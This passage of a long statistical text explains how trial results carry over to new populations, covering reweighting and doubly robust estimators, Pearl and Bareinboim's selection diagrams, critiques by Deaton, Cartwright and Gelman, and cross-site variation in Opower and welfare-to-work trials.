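Overlap fails if the source trial admitted only young people. The trial then has no information about the old, and a planner who applied its 10-point effect to everyone in the target would forecast an effect 5.6 points too high. The planner can validly either limit the forecast to the young or use outside knowledge about the old. Hotz and colleagues took the first option when they compared four American welfare-to-work programmes. Only the Arkansas programme had targeted parents of children under six, so they left these parents out of the comparison. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, notes that full overlap can be implausible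 in practice.

Eligibility rules are a common cause of missing overlap. According to *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018), a trial can still inform decisions about ineligible people if the rule that excluded them has no bearing on the outcome once $X$ is known. This may be true of a trial that recruited in a few regions for convenience, but it usually isn't true of one that excluded people with weak hearts if the treatment strains the heart.

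### When effects carry over but outcomes do not

Unconfounded location is stronger than the lemma needs. Step 2 of the proof uses only the equality

$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x,S=1]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x,S=0].$$

Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, call this condition effect invariance. Outcomes can be higher or lower in the target, as long as the average gap between $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ is the same in both environments for people with the same characteristics. The boom in the earlier example, which raised everyone's earnings by \$3,000, violates unconfounded location but not effect invariance.

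In the example, suppose that without the course the young score 50 and the old score 60 in the source, and that each group scores 5 points higher in the target, with or without the course. The forecast effect of 4.4 is still right. But a planner who used source data to forecast the target's average score with the course would get $0.3\times60+0.7\times62=61.4$, and the true figure is 66.4. As Dahabreh and colleagues point out, the weaker condition identifies effects but not average outcomes. This matters to a planner who needs to know how many people will reach a pass mark.

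Under the weaker condition, $X$ can include fewer characteristics. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) explains that carrying over average outcomes requires data on every characteristic that affects the outcome and is distributed differently at the two sites. For effect invariance, only the characteristics that change the size of the effect matter.

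However, effect invariance depends on the scale on which the effect is measured. If baseline risk differs between the sites for unmeasured reasons, the risk ratio and the risk difference can't both stay the same. Unconfounded location makes both potential outcomes match between the sites, so every measure of the effect matches too.

Effect invariance can also support comparisons that no trial has made. Suppose one trial compares drug A with a placebo and a trial elsewhere compares drug B with a placebo. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (2026) shows how to estimate the effect of A relative to B in the first population. Analysts reweight the second trial to the first trial's mix of patients and subtract B's effect from A's. Patients on placebo may fare differently in the two trials, as long as B's effect relative to placebo is the same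 in both populations given $X$.

### Three ways to estimate the effect

Applying the lemma takes only simple arithmetic when there are two age groups. With dozens of characteristics, most combinations occur once or never in the source, so analysts need a statistical model. The three families of estimator differ in what they model.

*Reweighting* models who is in the source. Each person in the trial gets the weight

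$$w(x)=\frac{f(x\mid S=0)}{f(x\mid S=1)},$$

which is how common people like them are in the target relative to the source. Analysts usually estimate it with a regression that predicts from $X$ which site a person belongs to. In a trial with 700 young and 300 old participants, each young person counts as 3/7 of a person and each old person as 7/3, which reproduces the target's mix.

The main weakness of reweighting is that the estimate can depend on very few people. After reweighting, the trial of 700 young and 300 old people is about as precise for the target as a trial of 570 people from the target would be. If only 10 of the 1,000 participants had been old, each would count as 70 people, and the trial would be only as precise as one with about 20 people. The weights will also be wrong if the model of who is in the source is wrong.

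*Outcome modelling* uses the source data to predict outcomes from $X$, usually with separate models for treated people and controls. Analysts apply both models to everyone in the target sample and average the differences between the two predictions. The estimate tends to be precise, but the method fails if the model has the wrong form. It is especially risky where overlap is poor, because a regression fitted to 20-year-olds will produce a precise-looking prediction for a 70-year-old.

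*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two. If $g_a(x)$ is the outcome model's prediction under treatment $a$, the estimated average outcome in the target is

$$\hat\mu(a)=\underbrace{\text{average of } g_a(X) \text{ in the target}}_{\text{outcome model}}+\underbrace{\text{weighted average of } Y-g_a(X) \text{ in source arm } a}_{\text{correction}}.$$

The estimated effect is $\hat\mu(1)-\hat\mu(0)$. Suppose the outcome model ignores age and predicts an effect of 7.6 for everyone. This prediction is 2.4 points too low for the young and 5.6 too high for the old. With the right weights, the correction is $0.3\times2.4-0.7\times5.6=-3.2$, which brings the estimate down to the true 4.4. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero at every $x$, so they still average out to zero under the wrong weights. The estimator therefore needs only one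 of the two models to be right. If both are wrong, there is no guarantee, and according to Dahabreh and colleagues, the estimator can do worse than the same wrong outcome model alone when some weights are very large.

Dahabreh and colleagues compared these estimators on simulated data in which people who benefited more were more likely to join the trial. The table shows results for about 200 trial participants out of a cohort of 2,000. The true average effect among people outside the trial was roughly 0.92.

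| Estimator | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result, unadjusted | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Reweighting | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| Reweighting, weights rescaled to a fixed total | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Outcome model | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Doubly robust, rescaled weights | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Reweighting removed the bias but added so much noise that its typical error was larger than the unadjusted trial's. With 1,000 participants, the rescaled version had a typical error of about 0.5, against 0.67 for the unadjusted trial. The outcome model did best in both cases, but every model in these simulations had the correct form, the condition that most favours outcome modelling. Since analysts rarely know the correct form, the doubly robust estimator seems like a sensible default.

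All three methods need a sample of people from the target, with $X$ recorded in the same way as in the trial, but they don't need those people's outcomes. Some versions of reweighting need only the target's averages of $X$. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) describes one that matches the trial's averages to the target's using the most even weights possible. The sample should represent everyone in the target. Chiu and Dahabreh (2022), in *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizability and transportability analyses*, warn against sampling only people who already use a particular treatment, because this changes whose effect is being estimated and can introduce serious bias.

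Analysts often run several estimators and check whether they agree. Dahabreh and colleagues did this for a trial comparing heart surgery with medication alone, in which many eligible patients had declined randomization. In the trial, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points. For the patients who declined, the estimated reductions ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points, and all the confidence intervals included zero. The agreement suggests that the choice of model mattered little, but it is not evidence of unconfounded location, because all the estimators rely on the same $X$ and none would account for an unmeasured modifier.

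### Conditions shared by a whole site

Site-level variables, whose influence Hotz and colleagues call "macro-effects", violate overlap whenever the target's value differs from the source's. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the example of applying a result from teaching hospitals to community clinics. The planner has to assume that the type of hospital makes no difference once the other characteristics are accounted for.

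With several source sites, analysts can model how the effect varies with a site-level variable, but the number of sites limits how complex the model can be. Suppose the course adds 10 points for the young in a town with 4 percent unemployment and 6 points in a town with 8 percent. A straight line through these two towns predicts 2 points at 12 percent unemployment. If the effect stops falling at 8 percent, the correct prediction is 6 points. A straight line fits any two towns, so two towns can't be used to test whether the relationship is linear. The towns also differ in wages, schools and instructors, any of which could explain the gap.

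Hotz and colleagues recommend choosing several source sites that are similar to the target and close to it in time, and recording people's past outcomes. A weak local economy probably lowers people's earnings before the programme, so comparing people with the same earnings history removes some of the difference between places. Galiani and Quistorff (2024), in *Assessing External Validity in Practice*, fit a regression model of subgroup effects to data from several sites and use it to extrapolate to new ones. They apply this method to identical slum-upgrading experiments in three countries, which are too few to support more than a very simple account of how national conditions matter.

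Dehejia and colleagues state the overlap condition for site-level variables as well as personal ones, so the target's conditions must lie within the range of the source sites. This is hard to meet for a typical programme, which has been tested in only one or two trials.

### Different treatments under one name

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) extends the notation to $Y(a,k)$, the outcome under treatment $a$ in version $k$. If three surgeons perform an operation, a patient has three potential outcomes with surgery. A patient who can't choose the surgeon wants to know the average effect over the surgeons they might get, which depends on how often each surgeon operates. That average carries over to another hospital if the same versions occur there in the same proportions, or if the version makes no difference to the outcome.

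Training programmes have the same problem. Suppose that for young people classroom teaching adds 12 points and help with self-study adds 4. Three quarters of young trainees at the source are in classrooms, which gives the average effect of 10. If only a quarter are in classrooms at the target, the effect among the young is 6, and the average effect in the target is 3.2 instead of 4.4. This calculation assumes that staff assign trainees to the two versions at random within each age group. Hotz and colleagues note that staff usually decide after interviews, so the trainees in classrooms may be the ones who gain most from classroom teaching. In that case, knowing the mix of versions at both sites is not enough to predict the effect in the target.

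This matters more when the name of a treatment is broader. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives the example of "prevention of obesity", which can be done in many ways. The control condition can also have versions. Hotz and colleagues assume that controls get no training at any site. That was reasonable for their data because the experiments barred controls from the programmes' services, but it would be a poor assumption about the sites that copied CET, where other local programmes offered similar training.

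Whether people follow a treatment also matters. People who volunteer for a drug trial may be more likely than others to finish their pills. *Generalizing and transporting inferences about the effects of treatment assignment* (2022) shows that if unmeasured traits influence both volunteering and adherence, reweighting without adherence data may not give the effect of offering the drug in the target population.

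### Effects that depend on how many people get the treatment

Suppose that 200 people compete for 100 jobs, so each has a 50 percent chance. A pilot trains 10 of them, which raises their chance to 80 percent. The other 190 share the remaining 92 jobs, so their chance falls to 48.4 percent. A randomised trial would correctly measure an effect of 31.6 points. If the programme then trains all 200, there are still only 100 jobs, so each person's chance returns to 50 percent and the programme has no effect on employment, even though the pilot was sound and the people and the town are the same.

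The pilot measured the effect of training a person while nearly everyone else stays untrained. A planner who wants to train everyone needs to compare a town where everyone is trained with one where nobody is. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) draws this distinction for markets, where the direct effect on a given kind of person is the effect with prices held fixed. A planner who relies on the direct effect alone leaves out the effect of the price changes a large programme causes. Adding detail to $X$ can't fix this, because the missing information is about how the market responds.

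A trial is still useful for programmes of about the same scale. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) shows that, under certain regularity conditions, the average effect from an experiment is informative about designs close to the one used. Applying the result to a different population as well is harder, and *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) calls external validity in such settings an open problem.

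### Learning from untreated people in the target

Outcomes for untreated people in the target are often available before anyone there gets the treatment. Hotz and colleagues use them to test unconfounded location. They match each control in the target to a similar control at the other sites and compare the outcomes. If the outcomes differ, people with the same $X$ are not alike at the different sites. If the controls match but the treated people don't, the programmes themselves probably differ. (In their own data, controls with recent work experience matched better than those without.)

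The test covers only half of the assumption, because controls reveal only $Y(0)$, not $Y(1)$. In the earlier example, if a home computer makes no difference to people who don't take the course, the controls will match even though the effect among the young is half as large in the target. A mismatch doesn't prove that the effect differs either, since effect invariance allows outcomes to differ.

Several recent methods use the same data to adjust the forecast, so they don't need to assume unconfounded location. Each must instead assume something about how untreated outcomes relate to treated ones. The simplest assumption is that the relative effect is the same for people with the same $X$. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) covers a new drug that nobody in the target has taken yet. Analysts observe the target's untreated risk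 and multiply it by the ratio from the trial.

In *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites*, Bateni, Yuan and colleagues (2025) allow for more complicated differences. They look for a transformation that turns the source's controls into the target's controls, while keeping characteristics such as age and sex comparable. They then apply it to the source's treated people to create an artificial treated group for the target. If scores among controls run from 40 to 60 in the source and from 80 to 120 in the target, the transformation might be doubling, and an effect of 10 points in the source would become 20 in the target.

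The method assumes that the same transformation is right for treated people. This is plausible when the difference between environments affects everyone, as better nursing helps all patients at a hospital, but not when it affects only one group. If controls in the target do well because a nearby college offers them the same course, the method also raises its prediction for the treated group, and forecasts a benefit when the true effect is close to zero. Bateni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption without treated people in the target. The treated outcomes must also lie within the range of the control outcomes, so the method can't handle treatments that produce results never seen without them.

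Wang, Abdeen and Ayer (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift*, start from several source trials. When the target has only a placebo group, they predict treatment effects using the trials whose placebo outcomes resemble the target's. This assumes that trials with similar placebo outcomes also have similar effects, which placebo data cannot confirm. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, the method still ranked patients well by how much they would benefit, but the accuracy of the predicted effects depended on how nearly the assumption held.

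With many source sites, researchers can estimate this relationship instead of assuming it. *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects across Heterogeneous Sites* (2023) uses data from past sites to estimate how subgroup effects vary with outcomes before the programme, then predicts the effects at a new site from its earlier outcomes. This still assumes that the new site follows the same pattern as the old ones.

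*Generalizing the Results from Social Experiments* (Gechter, 2024) assumes less and gives a range instead of a single number. A trial shows how scores are distributed with and without the treatment, but not which untreated low scorers would have scored high with it. The data are therefore consistent with several possible gains for low scorers. If the target has more untreated low scorers than the source, each possible gain implies a different average effect there, and Gechter calculates the bounds. He tested this on two remedial education experiments in India. The bounds calculated from one location's results contained the average effect in the other, which the standard method failed to recover.

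## Using causal diagrams to decide what can be carried over

Every method in the last section assumes something about what the source and the target share. Unconfounded location, for instance, requires the planner to have measured the right characteristics, but its definition doesn't help the planner choose them. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a way to choose them. In *External Validity: From do-calculus to Transportability across Populations* (2014), they argue that whether a result can be transported is a causal question, which data alone cannot settle. The answer depends on the processes that produce the measured variables, and on which of those processes differ between the two places.

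### Diagrams, interventions and selection nodes

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows. An arrow from $T$ to $Y$ means $T$ may directly affect $Y$, and a missing arrow means it doesn't. A two-headed arrow stands for a hidden cause of both variables. The one-way arrows never form a loop.

Diagrams help because observing people who took a treatment is different from giving it to them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic where doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The oldest fifth never recover on either treatment. With one choice of numbers, 37.5 percent of the patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do. But 40 percent of all patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0, compared with 30 percent if everyone got treatment 1.

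Pearl writes $P(y\mid t)$ for the outcomes of people who happen to get treatment $t$, and $P(y\mid do(t))$ for the outcomes if someone gave $t$ to everybody. In the diagram, $do(t)$ removes the arrows into $T$, because age and doctors' habits no longer affect who gets the treatment. A randomised trial estimates $P(y\mid do(t))$ directly.

A *selection diagram* is a causal diagram for two environments, with extra nodes, labelled $S$, for the differences between them. An arrow from $S$ to a variable means that the process behind that variable might differ between source and target, either in how it works or in its unmeasured inputs. Leaving the arrow out is a substantive claim that the process is the same in both places, whereas a suspicion that it differs is enough to draw one. An analyst who knows nothing about the target should therefore draw an arrow from $S$ to every variable, in which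 case the trial can't support any conclusions about the target.

### Three examples

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York City. Let $P$ stand for probabilities in Los Angeles and $P^*$ for those in New York.

In the first example, the cities differ in their mix of ages ($S\to A$). Age affects both who seeks treatment and how they fare, but no arrow runs from $S$ to the outcome, so people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The transport formula is

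$$P^*(y\mid do(t))=\sum_a P(y\mid do(t),a)\,P^*(a).$$

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's census. This is the same reweighting as in the earlier sections. Demographers have used it for about a century and call it standardisation.

In the second example, nobody recorded age, and the measured characteristic is language skill, $L$. Skill affects neither treatment nor outcome, and is correlated with them only because it depends on age. The two cities have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers acquire the skill at different ages from people in Los Angeles ($S\to L\leftarrow A$). The formula is now

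$$P^*(y\mid do(t))=P(y\mid do(t)).$$

The average result from Los Angeles applies unchanged, even though the cities differ in a characteristic with which the effect varies.

The effects within skill groups do not carry over, however. Take the course from the last section, which adds 10 points for young people and 2 for old people. If 80 percent of skilled people in Los Angeles are young, the effect among the skilled there is $0.8\times10+0.2\times2=8.4$ points. If only 30 percent of skilled New Yorkers are young, the effect among them is $0.3\times10+0.7\times2=4.4$ points. The subgroup has the same name in both cities, and a person needs the same language score to belong to it, but the effect is about half as large. In general,

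$$P^*(y\mid do(t),l)=\sum_a P(y\mid do(t),a)\,P^*(a\mid l),$$

so a skill group's effect changes whenever the relation between age and skill does.

The table completes this example and adds another version of New York, where skill depends on age in the same way as in Los Angeles but more people are young.

| | Los Angeles | New York, skill depends on age differently | New York, more young people |
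|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Skilled | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Effect among the skilled | 8.4 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect among the unskilled | 3.6 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Average effect | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

A planner who has only the trial results and each city's share of skilled people sees the same figures in both versions of New York. Reweighting by skill therefore gives $0.6\times8.4+0.4\times3.6=6.5$ points for both, which is too high for the first version and too low for the second. In the first version, a planner who used the Los Angeles subgroup results to offer the course only to skilled people would also have picked the group that gains less. To choose the right forecast, the planner has to know why the cities differ in skill, and Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the data cannot show this when nobody has measured age.

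The third example has a marker, $M$, on the path from treatment to outcome. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol and partly in other ways, and that it lowers cholesterol less reliably in New York ($S\to M$). The formula is

$$P^*(y\mid do(t))=\sum_m P(y\mid do(t),m)\,P^*(m\mid t).$$

The weights now depend on the treatment. Suppose that in the trial, the risk of a heart attack with the drug is 5 percent for people with low cholesterol and 15 percent for people with high cholesterol, and that without the drug these risks are 10 and 20 percent. In Los Angeles, 80 percent of people on the drug have low cholesterol, compared with 30 percent of people off it, so the drug cuts the overall risk from 17 to 7 percent. If only 50 percent of New Yorkers on the drug have low cholesterol, and still 30 percent of those off it, the drug cuts their overall risk from 17 to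 10 percent. The first formula, which uses New York's overall mix of cholesterol levels as the weights, would give a reduction of only 5 percentage points, because it applies the same mix to treated and untreated people and so leaves out the benefit of lowering cholesterol.

We can estimate New York's weights, $P^*(m\mid t)$, from cholesterol levels among people there who already take the drug and people who don't, so nobody has to run a second trial. But this works only if no hidden factor affects both cholesterol and either the choice to take the drug or the risk of a heart attack. If health-conscious people both take the drug and eat better, the weights will overstate how much the drug lowers cholesterol.

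### A test for transport

These examples follow from a general theorem. Erase the arrows into $T$, and choose some measured characteristics $X$. If $X$ and $T$ together block every path between $S$ and $Y$, the effect at each value of $X$ is the same in source and target. There are two ways to block a path:

- It passes through a variable in the chosen set that sends out an arrow along the path.
- It passes through a variable where two arrowheads meet, and neither that variable nor anything it influences is in the chosen set.

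In the age example, the path $S\to A\to Y$ is blocked once $X$ includes age. In the language example, the path is $S\to L\leftarrow A\to Y$. Because two arrowheads meet at $L$, this path is blocked as long as the analyst does not condition on skill, which is why the average effect carries over. Conditioning on skill opens the path, because once we know that someone is skilled, we can infer something about their age from the city they live in. So adjusting for more variables is not always safer, even though unconfounded location seems easier to believe as the list of characteristics grows.

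When every variable in $X$ is fixed before treatment, passing this test also justifies the reweighting formula for the average effect. Variables that the treatment changes, such as cholesterol, require a more general result. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect *transportable* if the source's experimental and observational data, together with the target's observational data, determine it uniquely in every model that fits the selection diagram. They write the target effect as $P(y\mid do(t),s)$ and rewrite it using the three rules of the *do-calculus*. These rules allow an analyst to drop an observation, drop an action, or exchange one for the other when the diagram implies the right independence. The effect is transportable if and only if the rules can produce an expression where no term contains both $S$ and a $do$. The analyst can then estimate the terms with a $do$ from the source's experiments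 and the terms with $S$ from the target's observational data.

The resulting formula also shows what to measure. In one of their examples, which has seven variables, investigators can ignore two of them entirely.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a formula for the target effect whenever one exists. The procedure breaks the effect into factors and takes each factor unchanged from the source experiment where it can. Otherwise, it computes the factor from the target's observational data, if possible. If neither works for some factor, it stops and returns the part of the diagram that prevents the effect from being carried over.

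The procedure is *complete*, which means that when it fails, no other method can succeed with the same diagram and data. *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) states that the analyst can then get an answer only by strengthening the assumptions.

### When transport is impossible

The smallest case in which an effect can't be carried over has only two measured variables. The treatment affects the outcome, a hidden factor affects both, and $S$ points to the outcome. Suppose half of the people in each place carry a gene, and when people choose for themselves, all carriers take the treatment and no one else does. In the source, treated non-carriers and untreated carriers do well and everyone else does badly, so half of each arm of the trial does well. In the target, everyone does well.

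But everyone in the target is either a treated carrier or an untreated non-carrier, so the target data don't show what the treatment does to a non-carrier. The source data can't show this either, because the arrow from $S$ allows outcomes to arise differently in the target. Bareinboim and Pearl construct two models that agree on all the available data. If everyone in the target took the treatment, half of them would do well in one model and all of them would in the other.

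The average effect is just as undetermined. If only treated non-carriers would do badly in the target, treating everyone instead of no one lowers the share who do well by 50 percentage points. If only untreated carriers would do badly, it raises the share by 50 points. A larger trial in the source wouldn't help determine which case is true.

When an arrow runs from $S$ to the outcome but there is no hidden factor, the target's own observational data still give the effect, and the trial is unnecessary. An arrow from $S$ to the treatment alone is harmless, because it means only that people in the two places differ in how readily they seek treatment, and randomisation removes that difference.

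The procedure is also strict, because it allows any variable to modify the effect of any other. On a diagram, the boom that raised everyone's earnings by \$3,000 is an arrow from $S$ to earnings. If motivation is a hidden cause of both training and earnings, transport is impossible under the procedure, but an analyst who assumes effect invariance can still carry the effect over. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that such assumptions justify transport in more cases than their theorems do. Cinelli and Pearl's work on mechanisms, which produced the Russian roulette example, takes this approach. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of applied studies, reports that their method covers cases where only some of the mechanisms match, and that Cinelli and Pearl tried it on trials of vitamin A and child mortality in Indonesia and Nepal.

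### Several sources and partial knowledge

Two sources can sometimes determine an effect that neither determines alone. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, consider a drug that affects survival only through a marker. City $a$ resembles the target in how the drug changes the marker, but not in how the marker affects survival. City $b$ is the other way round. The target effect is then

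$$P^*(y\mid do(t))=\sum_m P^{(a)}(m\mid do(t))\;P^{(b)}(y\mid do(m)).$$

Suppose the drug raises the share of people with a healthy marker from 30 to 70 percent in city $a$. In city $b$, an experiment that changes the marker itself finds that the risk of death is 5 percent with a healthy marker and 15 percent without one. The drug should then cut the target's risk of death from 12 to 8 percent. A conventional meta-analysis, which averages the drug's total effects in the two cities, would not generally give this answer. There is a complete procedure for this problem too.

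According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the original theory requires the source and target to have the same variables and the same arrows. An intervention must also mean the same thing in both, and the analyst must know which mechanisms might differ. The paper proposes a more general version. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to look for a suitable set of characteristics when nobody knows the diagram. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) extends selection diagrams to people who influence one another, with one selection node for differences in the people and another for differences in the network between them.

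When a result can't be carried over exactly, data from the source environments may still limit what the answer could be in the target. Park and Lee calculate such bounds for a decision-maker who learns by trying out actions. The decision-maker can drop an action without trying it if its best possible result in the target is worse than another action's worst possible result.

### Does anyone know enough to draw the diagram?

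The main objection to this approach is that people rarely have the knowledge it requires. Its best-known advocates are Deaton and Cartwright, in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018). They start from the idea that a cause usually works only alongside supporting factors. For example, paying parents to take their children to a clinic cannot improve the children's health if there is no clinic. The average effect in a trial therefore depends on how common the supporting factors were among the participants. *When randomization is not enough* applies this view to trials of β-blockers (a class of heart drugs) that reached different results. The drugs may reliably reduce the heart's demand for oxygen, but whether patients do better depends on their circumstances.

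An analyst can add known supporting factors to a diagram, but Deaton and Cartwright think that social and economic structures determine which causal pathways exist. They also think that representing a structure as a named yes-or-no variable does not reveal which of its details matter. In an earlier article, they complained that carrying a result elsewhere requires a complete and correct account of the causal structure, even though randomised trials are meant to make such an account unnecessary.

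Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, answers that the two kinds of knowledge are different. Researchers may be totally ignorant of why people choose a treatment, which is the problem a trial deals with. But they may know a good deal about the differences between populations that matter for transport, partly because they control how they recruit people. He also uses completeness to rebut the charge that the assumptions are too strong, because if the theory shows an assumption to be necessary, every other method requires it too, or a substitute for it.

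Pearl also thinks that the alternative, listing threats to external validity, is worse. Most writing on the subject takes this approach, including Campbell and Stanley's list. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that citing threats makes a researcher look prudent, whereas stating the conditions under which a result would carry over invites criticism, so researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A list of threats doesn't help a planner make a decision, and a planner who goes ahead has assumed that the threats don't matter, even if nobody wrote this down.

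Deaton and Cartwright replied that they were happy to recommend the method, with caveats. It excludes simultaneous causation, such as supply, demand and price all determining one another, which is a large part of economics. Knowing only some of the differences between two populations is also not enough, because each missing arrow from $S$ is an assumption that something is the same in both. The theorems establish which facts must hold for a forecast to be right, but give no reason to believe that they do.

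The last point seems correct, and completeness doesn't rebut it, because proving that every method needs some assumption doesn't make that assumption more likely to be true. Pearl's argument about recruitment is also stronger for differences between people than for differences between places. The organisations that copied the CET job-training programme had some control over whom they recruited, but none over the local economy or the courses that other colleges offered. A selection diagram for those sites should therefore have had an arrow from $S$ to earnings. Because training and earnings probably also had hidden causes in common, the procedure would not have allowed the San Jose result to be carried over without further assumptions. That would have been a useful warning, and drawing the arrow required only a suspicion that the labour markets differed.

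The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in a review of Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*, rejects its claim that some problems involving differences between populations would have looked hopeless before Pearl's methods. Statisticians already had regressions with interactions, poststratification (reweighting subgroup estimates to match a population) and multilevel models, which estimate both the effect at each site and how much effects vary between sites. Gelman agrees that statisticians pay too little attention to where their assumptions come from. But in the problems he has worked on, "everything is connected to everything else", so he doesn't expect to find a simple diagram with many arrows missing.

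Gelman is right that poststratification gives the correct answer in the age example, but it gives the wrong one in the language example. The diagram adds something there, because a better-fitting regression on the same data wouldn't reveal the mistake. His remark about connections is harder to answer, because an arrow doesn't show how large a difference is. A trivial difference between two labour markets and a depression in one of them look the same on a selection diagram, and if everything differs a little, the procedure will rule out nearly every transport. A multilevel model can instead treat the new site as another draw from the range of sites already studied and give a forecast with a margin of error. That assumes the new site is not unusual, and the forecast is only useful if effects at past sites were reasonably similar.

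## How much effects have varied across sites

For a few treatments, researchers have enough trials to compare the effects across sites. They first have to allow for noise, because estimates from two sites will differ even if the treatment works equally well at both.

### Separating noise from real variation

In trials of job training under America's Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, evaluators approached 200 sites and 16 agreed to take part, with about 270 people each on average. As Allcott (2015) explains in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, these samples are too small to show whether training had the same effect everywhere. If half the people at each site got training, the estimates from two sites would have to differ by about a third of the standard deviation of earnings for the difference to be statistically significant. For welfare recipients in the 1980s, that could be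 about \$1,500 a year, far more than most training added.

A hierarchical model, another name for a multilevel model, separates the two sources of variation. Let $\theta_s$ be the true effect at site $s$ and $y_s$ the estimate of it, with standard error $\sigma_s$. The usual model is

$$\theta_s\sim N(\mu,\omega^2),\qquad y_s\sim N(\theta_s,\sigma_s^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect across sites and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The variance of the estimates is then roughly $\omega^2$ plus the average $\sigma_s^2$.

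Allcott's own data come from Opower, a company that mails households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and offering tips for saving energy. He collected 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million American households. The reports cut electricity use by 1.31 percent on average, and the site estimates ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 percent. These estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points and an average standard error of 0.18, so noise accounts for about a sixth of their variance and $\omega$ is about $\sqrt{0.45^2-0.18^2}=0.41$.

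The same model gives a better estimate for each site, by a method called partial pooling. Vivalt (2019) sets out the formula in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, and it can be written as

$$\hat\theta_s=w_s\,y_s+(1-w_s)\,\mu,\qquad w_s=\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+\sigma_s^2}.$$

Suppose an Opower site has an estimate of 2.5 percent. With a standard error of 0.18, the site's own data get 84 percent of the weight, and the pooled estimate is 2.3 percent. With a standard error of 0.8, that weight falls to 21 percent and the pooled estimate to 1.6 percent. The ISIS-2 investigators' advice to rely more on the overall result when a subgroup is an outlier follows the same logic.

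A new site has no data yet, so the forecast is $\mu$, with a standard deviation of about $\omega$. For Opower, the forecast is 1.3 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.5 to 2.1 percent. More trials would make the estimates of $\mu$ and $\omega$ more precise, but they would not make $\omega$ smaller. To narrow the range, a forecaster has to find out why the sites differ.

### Four welfare-to-work programmes

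Hotz and colleagues tried to do this with four Work INcentive (WIN) programmes, which American states ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. Their sample has 7,916 women in San Diego, Baltimore, Arkansas and Virginia. Arkansas spent \$118 per trainee, mostly on group job search, while Baltimore spent \$953 and also offered skills and on-the-job training.

In the first year, the effect on employment ranged from 2 percentage points in Arkansas to 12 in San Diego. In the second year, it ranged from 3 points in Baltimore to 9 in San Diego. A standard test of equal effects, calculated from the published t-statistics, gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the first year and 0.3 for the second. So the effects differed across sites in the first year, but the second-year differences could be due to chance.

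Hotz and colleagues then forecast each site's outcomes from the other three, matching women on education, race, marital status, number of children and earnings over the past year. They also adjusted for local employment and wages, and made separate forecasts for women who had and had not worked in the past year.

The forecasts looked much more accurate for women with recent work. Among San Diego's controls, the forecast of first-year earnings was off by \$181 (5 percent) for women with recent work and by \$285 (28 percent) for those without. Only the first error was well within the range expected by chance. Using several source sites also helped. With Arkansas as the only source, the error for San Diego controls with recent work rose from \$181 to \$1,278.

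These are errors in forecasting outcomes, but a planner usually cares more about the effect. The error in the forecast effect is the error for trainees minus the error for controls. The table shows this calculation for the first-year earnings of women without recent work. Each error is the actual figure minus the forecast.

| | San Diego | Arkansas | Baltimore | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error for controls | \$285 | −\$678 | −\$523 | \$478 |
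| Error for trainees | \$326 | −\$333 | −\$492 | \$289 |
| Error for the effect | \$41 | \$345 | \$31 | −\$189 |

Much of the error cancels, as it would if something unmeasured raised or lowered everyone's earnings at a site, so effect invariance came closer to holding than unconfounded location did. It still failed badly in Arkansas, where the error was about as large as the effect (\$330).

For women with recent work, the same subtraction gives errors of \$279, \$1,268, \$6 and \$777. These are mostly larger, but earnings vary so much in this group that none is statistically significant. A failure of adjustment would therefore have been hard to detect, which is partly why Hotz and colleagues report that adjustment worked for these women.

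The effects of training also varied less across sites among women without recent work, even though their earnings were harder to forecast. In the second year, training raised their earnings at all four sites, by between \$220 and \$540, and the differences between sites are no larger than chance would produce. Among women with recent work, the estimates ranged from a loss of \$230 to a gain of \$720.

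### The same natural experiment in 61 countries

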